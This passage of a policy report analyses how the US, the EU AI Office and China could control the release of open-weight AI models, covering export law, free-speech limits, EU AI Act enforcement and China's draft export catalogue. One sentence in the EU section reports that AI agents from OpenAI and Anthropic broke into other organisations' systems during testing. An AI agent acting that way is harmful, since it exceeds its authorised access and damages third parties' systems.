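None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs in September. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

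*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry. To override his veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

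Some Republicans may cooperate. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the stalled talks for his party, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. It lists safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading proposals. A testing law therefore looks more likely than one requiring a licence to publish weights, though the testing law could also fail.

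### What export-control law covers

Without a new statute, an agency's best legal basis for requiring a licence to publish weights would be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

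The Commerce Department's export regulations generally exclude published information, meaning software or technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. One reason is that a licence cannot stop a foreign state from getting what anyone can download. The other is constitutional, because requiring a licence to publish restricts speech. On the usual reading, a developer removes its weights from export control by posting them for everyone.

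The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, known as the diffusion rule, kept this exclusion. Its licence requirement applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted any weaker than the best open model because controlling them would have achieved little. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would end the rule.

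Commerce wrote the exclusion for published information and could try to narrow it. Its regulations already make a partial exception to it for encryption software. But a developer could argue in court that the export law Congress passed does not let Commerce control what Americans publish at home. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance.

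A pending case may clarify how far the 2018 law reaches. According to the news site SAN, a company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June sued over the export directive, challenging it based on the scope of export-control law rather than free speech.

### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

A prior restraint is a government measure that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The presumption is not absolute, and in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information. Refusing a licence to publish weights could likewise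 become pointless if an equivalent open model were released abroad.

The closest precedent for weights concerns encryption. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his academic paper about it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court ruled that the code and the paper were both speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional.

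That opinion is weaker support for open weights than people often assume. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it for a rehearing, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing finished, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling, as SAN reports. The opinion also concerned code that programmers could read to learn how Bernstein's method worked, which is much harder to do with weights.

### Are weights speech?

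Those who think weights are speech argue that code doesn't lose protection just because a machine can run it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites a comment in which the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that weights communicate information to a computer and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Researchers can also learn from weights, even if they need software to do it.

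Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no general right to distribute weights. According to SAN, he would protect the research papers and readable source code behind a model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns what the weights do, not what they express. Courts have accepted similar reasoning about code. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function.

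The DVD ruling suggests that a licence might survive a court challenge even if weights count as speech. But in that case Congress had written the ban, and the court enforced it after a trial. A licence would make every covered developer wait for an official's permission, even if their model is harmless, so a judge could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech campaigners at The Eternally Radical Idea, called even the June directive on hosted models a prior restraint or licensing system.

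### Safeguards a court would probably demand

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. A 1965 Supreme Court decision suggests what those protections might be. Maryland required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. The court struck the law down because a censor who refused a film did not have to act quickly or justify the refusal before a judge.

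A law requiring a licence to publish weights would need narrow criteria. An official could refuse almost any model as "unsafe", but far fewer if the law allowed refusal only when the weights would substantially help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. The law would also need to give the agency a short deadline. To refuse a licence, the agency should have to go to court promptly and prove the danger, and a judge could examine secret evidence in private.

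Export-control law is a poor basis for requiring a licence to publish weights. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a developer would have fewer grounds for appeal. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also need changes before it could support a licence requirement, because it sets no deadline for decisions, no standard for refusing a licence and no process for appeal.

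### Controls beyond the developer

If the courts protected publication itself, the government could still regulate some of the companies that distribute, run or buy models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

| Control point | What a rule could require | What it would miss |
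|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Refuse or remove unlicensed weights | File-sharing networks, foreign repositories and altered copies |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run unlicensed models, and check who customers are | Small models on private computers, and foreign data centres |
| Government purchasing | Buy only models that passed a review | Developers with no interest in government contracts, and attackers |

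A hosting platform such as Hugging Face is the most direct place to intervene, because most people download weights from a few large repositories. A platform could hold each upload until it had checked for a licence, restrict downloads to approved users or remove files after an official order. In 2022 Hugging Face voluntarily disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive online forum, but people who already had the files could keep sharing them.

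A platform could use digital fingerprints to detect exact copies of a model's weights, but not altered ones. To find altered copies, it would have to compare models more closely, which takes expertise and computing power. A ban on hosting weights might also face the same constitutional challenge as a ban on publishing them, since the platform is the means of publication.

Rules for cloud providers raise fewer speech problems because they regulate a computing service. The government is already moving in this direction. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. A rule against renting out computers to run an unlicensed model would have some effect on Kimi K3, which needs dozens of specialised chips, but almost none on Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single machine.

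The government can use its purchasing to persuade developers, who may submit their models for review to win contracts. NTIA mentions purchasing rules as a way to promote open models, but officials could also use them to demand tests or punish a company. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department for labelling it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic would probably prove unlawful retaliation and temporarily blocked the measure, according to SAN.

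### Would a licence be good policy?

Supporters of licensing can point out that companies may refuse voluntary review and that the public cannot see its rules. An agency acting under a statute would normally have to publish its criteria and defend them in court, and Congress could question its officials. The agency could also compel a developer to hand over training data and test thresholds, which OpenAI declined to share with METR. An OpenAI executive endorsed part of this argument in a remark quoted in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Five Democratic senators also want a public framework set out in law. They warned in August that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese open ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White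 House AI Model Oversight*.

OpenAI's support also shows the risk of regulatory capture. Just Security argues that leading companies can use cooperation with the government to look responsible and keep out competitors. Hawley shares some of this suspicion. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he rejects any role for companies in writing their own regulations and proposes making them liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause damage. Even an agency that spared small developers the cost of testing would need technical advice from people who understand the largest models.

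A licence would also give political appointees a new way to favour or punish companies. The Pentagon case makes this a practical concern, but it also shows that courts can intervene. Anthropic could ask a judge for protection because it had a recognised legal claim. A licensing law should therefore give developers a claim they can take to court, and protect the officials who run the tests from being dismissed over an unwelcome result.

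Technical rules can become outdated before an agency has used them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 37 billion of its weights for each one. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight and token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, so the bill would not have covered the model that prompted Zhipu to publish its own. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a congressional resolution approving it became law. A threshold based on tested abilities would last longer, though officials would have to test a model to know whether it needed a licence.

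Foreign releases are the hardest problem. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not impose similar restrictions, and that investment and talent might move abroad. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply to a foreign company that supplied a model for use in American commerce, but a company with no American assets could ignore the fine. In early December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, so a licence requirement would mostly have delayed models weaker than one Americans could already download. It would have mattered much more if an American company had planned to publish the weights of a leading closed model.

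## What can the EU AI Office do about an open-weight model?

The European Commission already has some of the power over AI releases that Congress is debating whether to give a US agency. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer can publish a model's weights without the Office's approval. But the developer must assess its most capable models for serious risks, and the Commission can fine it or tell it to take a model off the market.

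### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, this category covers models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

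Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total amount of computing before the main training run begins, so the Commission may learn of a model months before there are any weights to publish. The notice should give this estimate and explain the calculation, but it need not say when the model will be released or whether its weights will be open.

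The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and private users, and the model's autonomy, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter. Designation is important for open models because some take relatively little compute to train. By the estimate in the previous section, DeepSeek needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU threshold. But officials would struggle to count the users of a downloadable model, since nobody has to register to run a copy.

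A developer can ask the Commission to take its model out of the category. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, which is sensible for open weights because other people can remove the safeguards. The developer may instead argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission says this standard will rise as models improve, so an open model a few months behind the closed ones might leave the category even though it is more dangerous than models that were in it a year earlier. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

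### Why the open-source exemption falls away

The Act excuses many open-source developers from paperwork, on the grounds that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent and helps research. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | No | Yes |
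| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure | No | Yes |

Even a modest model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires large companies to sign an agreement before selling access, so it would probably not qualify. A licence may still include proportionate safety restrictions, and a developer may check users' identities if the checks do not discriminate unfairly.

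### What a developer must do before release

Article 55 sets the extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that the Commission expects developers to address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The guidelines call for more thorough assessments before key decisions in a model's life, and publishing the weights is plainly one.

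The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer should set out in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and send the AI Office a report on the results. It should normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find a qualified evaluator. If the risk is too high by its own criteria, the developer should not go ahead. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but it has to explain that decision to the AI Office.

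The Code does not ban open weights or set a separate procedure for them. It calls for safeguards that, given how the developer plans to distribute the model, can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This standard is hard to meet for a downloadable model because nobody has yet found safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. A developer following the Code would have to show that its model was acceptably safe even without such safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them.

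Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French developer, among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers. The Code therefore had the least support among the companies that publish many of the most capable open models. These companies must still comply with Article 55, but can show compliance another way.

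### From a letter to a fine

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. For instance, it could ask for the danger thresholds that OpenAI did not share with METR.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows access to the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Casper and colleagues recommended this kind of access for a serious audit.

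The Commission may hire independent experts for an evaluation. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months. This rule would raise doubts about the independence of Faculty, the evaluator that Anthropic chose first, because Faculty's owner has business ties to Anthropic.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also issue a warning. Under Article 90, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires more than half the members to agree, so an alert from the full panel would need 31 votes. The Commission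 may then use any of its powers, but it does not have to. The panel's role is advisory, much like that of the American board that considered the bird flu papers.

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its basic duties, or that it reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine. Developers may also offer their own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

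Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

These caps would not always deter a harmful release. If the developer in example A had a turnover of €200 million, the largest possible fine, €15 million, would be only about a tenth of its $150 million gain. A fine of that size could ruin a small open-source laboratory, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them.

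The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and that period restarts when the Commission takes an investigative step such as requesting information. A developer that publishes weights without testing them could therefore face a fine years later.

### Can the Office stop an upload?

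Under the AI Act, a developer that has notified the Commission and done its assessments may publish the weights without waiting for a reply. The EU's law on genetically modified organisms, by contrast, requires prior consent.

The Commission can sometimes intervene before a model is released. Its July regulation lets it order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs both evidence that the developer has probably broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If a developer were about to publish a dangerous model without assessing what people could do with the weights, the Commission could treat the missing assessment as the infringement.

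No one has challenged this power in court, but a developer would have grounds to. The Act mentions requests to restrict a model but not urgent orders, and the Commission wrote the regulation under provisions that let it set procedures. A court might find that stopping a release goes beyond procedure. The Commission would also need to learn of the planned release in time, which is hard if the developer has hidden the model or not signed the Code.

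### What an order can achieve after publication

An order to withdraw an open-weight model cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawing a system (preventing further supply) from recalling it (getting it back or disabling it). A developer can partly withdraw open weights by deleting its own files, but it has no practical way to recall them. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, adds that thousands of versions with their safeguards removed already circulate on Hugging Face.

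Deleting the official files would still make it harder to get a genuine copy, and cautious companies might stop using the model. But the Commission's guidelines treat the developer as the provider even when another company runs the repository, so a request under Article 93 would not bind Hugging Face. The Commission could ask the platform to remove other people's copies voluntarily. It might also try the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that requires platforms to deal with illegal content, though it is unclear whether a withdrawn model would count.

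An order would have more effect on later versions. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same main training run as one model, so a single restriction could cover unreleased improved versions. The Commission could also use what it learned from one release to demand better tests before the next.

The Office has the most leverage over a developer that sells other things in Europe. It could restrict the hosted version of the model, and the developer would have European customers and contracts to protect. A developer could try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from distribution. Under the guidelines, a company that then built the model into a product and sold it in Europe would take over the provider's duties. The Commission could enforce those duties against that company, but these rules would still not cover an ordinary user with a downloaded copy.

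### A Chinese developer, Mistral and a modifier

The Act applies to a Chinese developer as soon as it offers a model in the EU, which includes uploading the model to a public repository where people in the EU can download it. If such a developer publishes a model as capable as Kimi K3 and the model poses systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and carry out all the assessments in Article 55. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these duties, but may be unable to collect the fine if the company has no European assets.

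CFG points out that Chinese models dominate open-weight adoption, so an order that cut off new versions could also hurt European companies. The Commission would have to weigh that harm against the limited protection the order would provide. Access to European customers is probably the strongest incentive for a Chinese developer to cooperate, but it matters little to one that gives its models away and has no plans to sell in Europe.

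Mistral is much easier to regulate. It is based in Paris and has signed the Code, and European courts can enforce a fine against it. If it published a model with systemic risk under a permissive licence, it would have to give the Commission the same evidence that OpenAI must. But CFG estimated that Mistral's models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones on standard benchmarks, which would help Mistral argue that a model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

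The Commission also has mixed interests in a case like this, although its officials do not profit from a release as a developer does. It wants a strong European AI industry, and its InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion for investment. Officials may hesitate to restrict Europe's best-known developer, particularly if a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model.

Someone who modifies a published model is likely to escape the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider if the change significantly alters the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly what DeepSeek used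 to train V3 from scratch, and far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

The Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The wording of the general test supports this argument, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. A hobbyist who shares a modified model for free may fall outside the Act anyway, which covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

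A better use of the Act is to hold the original developer responsible for testing such changes. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks of larger modifications, so the developer should foresee many of the smaller ones, including the cheap removal of safeguards. Under this reading, Meta could not have published the first Muse Spark with only its original report, which did not cover fine-tuning by attackers.

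### What the Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

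Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reported on 11 October that Chinese companies were among those contacted and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission has not published the companies' names, so outsiders cannot tell how many open-weight developers answered.

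Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, reports that the Office questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about safety. The Office wrote to those two about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents, which happened during testing. If the Act does not cover a model until it reaches the market, the Office would have less power to examine a model before its weights are released.

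These requests do not imply that anyone broke the law. Published accounts up to early December mention no fine and no order to restrict an open model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Office cannot yet apply the full rules to many open models in use.

The Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", as the first choice and says formal powers may follow if they fail. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, including complaints from companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who knew a developer had skipped a test could warn the Office before the weights went online.

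It is harder to judge whether the Office has enough expertise. In 2025 the Commission said the Office employed more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and some worked on promoting AI. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it can call on the scientific panel. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), in September the Commission was still building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until those facilities work, the Office will depend heavily on developers' documents and outside evaluators.

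Informal talks suit a hosted model because the developer can keep changing the model during the talks. For an open model, the Office would need to start talks when it receives the notice about training, and ask then whether the developer intends to publish the weights. It would still have no right to make the developer wait for an answer before publishing, but it could insist on seeing the tests of modified versions while there was time to act on them.

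## What say does the Chinese government have over open releases?

The Chinese government can act before a developer releases a model's weights, whereas the EU's rules apply once the developer offers the model in Europe. In July 2026, Beijing let Moonshot AI publish the weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang report that K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, based on blind tests by developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

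### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that the country had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. An open release partly makes up for this, because developers around the world improve the model on hardware that China doesn't have to supply.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Huawei needs software that gets the most out of its hardware. It can tune that software to any model whose weights are public. A team led by a Shenzhen research institute has used Huawei chips for the later stages of training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). The state-owned operator China Telecom went further and used 8,192 Huawei chips for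 the main training of an open model with 285 billion weights, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026).

Foreign adoption of Chinese open models brings China influence. Developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on it. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that receive open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with" them.

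The state also wants models for its own use. Banks, ministries and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to hold the weights but a weaker reason to publish them, since the government could have a developer hand over copies privately. The other three reasons depend on publication.

### The jurists' three tiers and the July meetings

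In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a round table on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file information with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or developers could open it only in a limited way under strict control.

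Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang would restrict models based on their danger, while Chen's tiers depend more on a technology's strategic importance.

According to a Reuters report of 7 July that Cheung and Wang cite, the Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials there also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Moonshot launched K3 nine days after the report, so the talks had not yet stopped open releases of frontier models.

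### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI; six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. China has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, and battery manufacturing in July 2025, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

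The restricted entries cover weights directly, along with source code, model architecture and training methods. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists the grounds on which a large model would need a licence.

| Ground | Which models it would catch |
|---|---|
| Training data | Models offered as a service after training on China's "important data" |
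| Computing | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Size | Models with at least two trillion weights |
| Rank | Models in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export |

"Important data" means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Reports differ on how this criterion combines with the others. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes models that either were trained on important data and have two trillion weights, or rank in the top ten. On that reading, the size test might not cover a huge model trained only on public data.

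Akin and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订*, both treat each ground as sufficient by itself. The Chinese firm's analysis of the exceptions makes this reading more convincing. A developer may use important data, up to 0.1% of the total, if it also meets conditions such as keeping that data out of the model's answers. The firm points out that this exception applies only to the data ground, which would make little sense if the grounds worked as a single test.

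The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Chinese developers reduce the computation they need by building models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion weights but uses 95 billion at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

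The size threshold matters more. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion weights, including Kimi K3, and expects more because several other developers have models at or near one trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion. But developers choose how large to make a model, so they could stay just under the threshold.

Rank is the vaguest ground for requiring a licence. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms but does not name them, and rankings often disagree. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it was unusually safe, which makes sense if the government wants to protect valuable technology but not if it only wants to stop dangerous releases. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary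 in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, interprets the whole list as a country guarding its core assets now that it leads in some fields.

### How the draft treats open releases

The draft makes two concessions to open source. Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would be outside the controls. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time could get an automatic licence, which officials issue as a matter of course. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson saying such exports could proceed upon registration. The automatic licence would not be available for models in the six banned groups, such as those trained on "core data", the most sensitive class.

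The ministries write the Catalogue, but provinces help to apply it. Under rules from 2009, an exporter applies to its province's commerce department, which decides with the local science department, normally within 30 working days. ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau in 2020, when it was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business. Local officials may have a conflict of interest if they want a company in their province to succeed. Automatic licences might follow a different route, and Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details.

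One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, and this duty lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they are covered. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the duty includes exports already under way.

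Publishing weights does not fit neatly into these categories. The registration form has fields for a recipient and a destination, and a public upload has neither. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, so on the more convincing reading it is a restricted model whatever data Moonshot used. Even on the Bloomberg reading, it would probably have been restricted because it topped a coding leaderboard. But the draft would not affect weights that are already public, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's in July.

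Suppose Moonshot had a second model of the same size and rank, still unpublished and with no banned features. The final rules could change the treatment shown here.

| What Moonshot does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Sells hosted access to foreign customers | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
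| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Needs a licence, which officials may refuse |

Moonshot would find it easier to release the weights publicly than to give them to one bank, and once they were public it could freely install them at the bank. This arrangement suits a government that wants Chinese models to spread but doesn't want a single foreign buyer to acquire the technology privately. It is an odd safety measure, because attackers can download a public model, while the bank is a customer Moonshot can identify.

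ChinaTalk points out that a model published before the draft rules become final would count as public technology, so companies may rush out releases they would otherwise have tested for longer.

### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. "Approval" is probably too strong a word for this, though The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* both use it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration lets the ministry track exports and guard against risks, and is not the same as a licence.

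The claim is also hard to check because the post did not identify the models or the countries involved, as Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) observes. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore learned of some open releases before they happened, whereas the EU's AI Office has no right to such notice.

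聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that two lawyers quoted in the state-media post said officials had revised the draft in response to companies' concerns before the public saw it. The post was defending the policy, but the generous treatment of open source makes the lawyers' account plausible.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later Bloomberg still described the rules as a draft. No final Catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so registration remains in force. Open releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and China Telecom's model appeared later that month.

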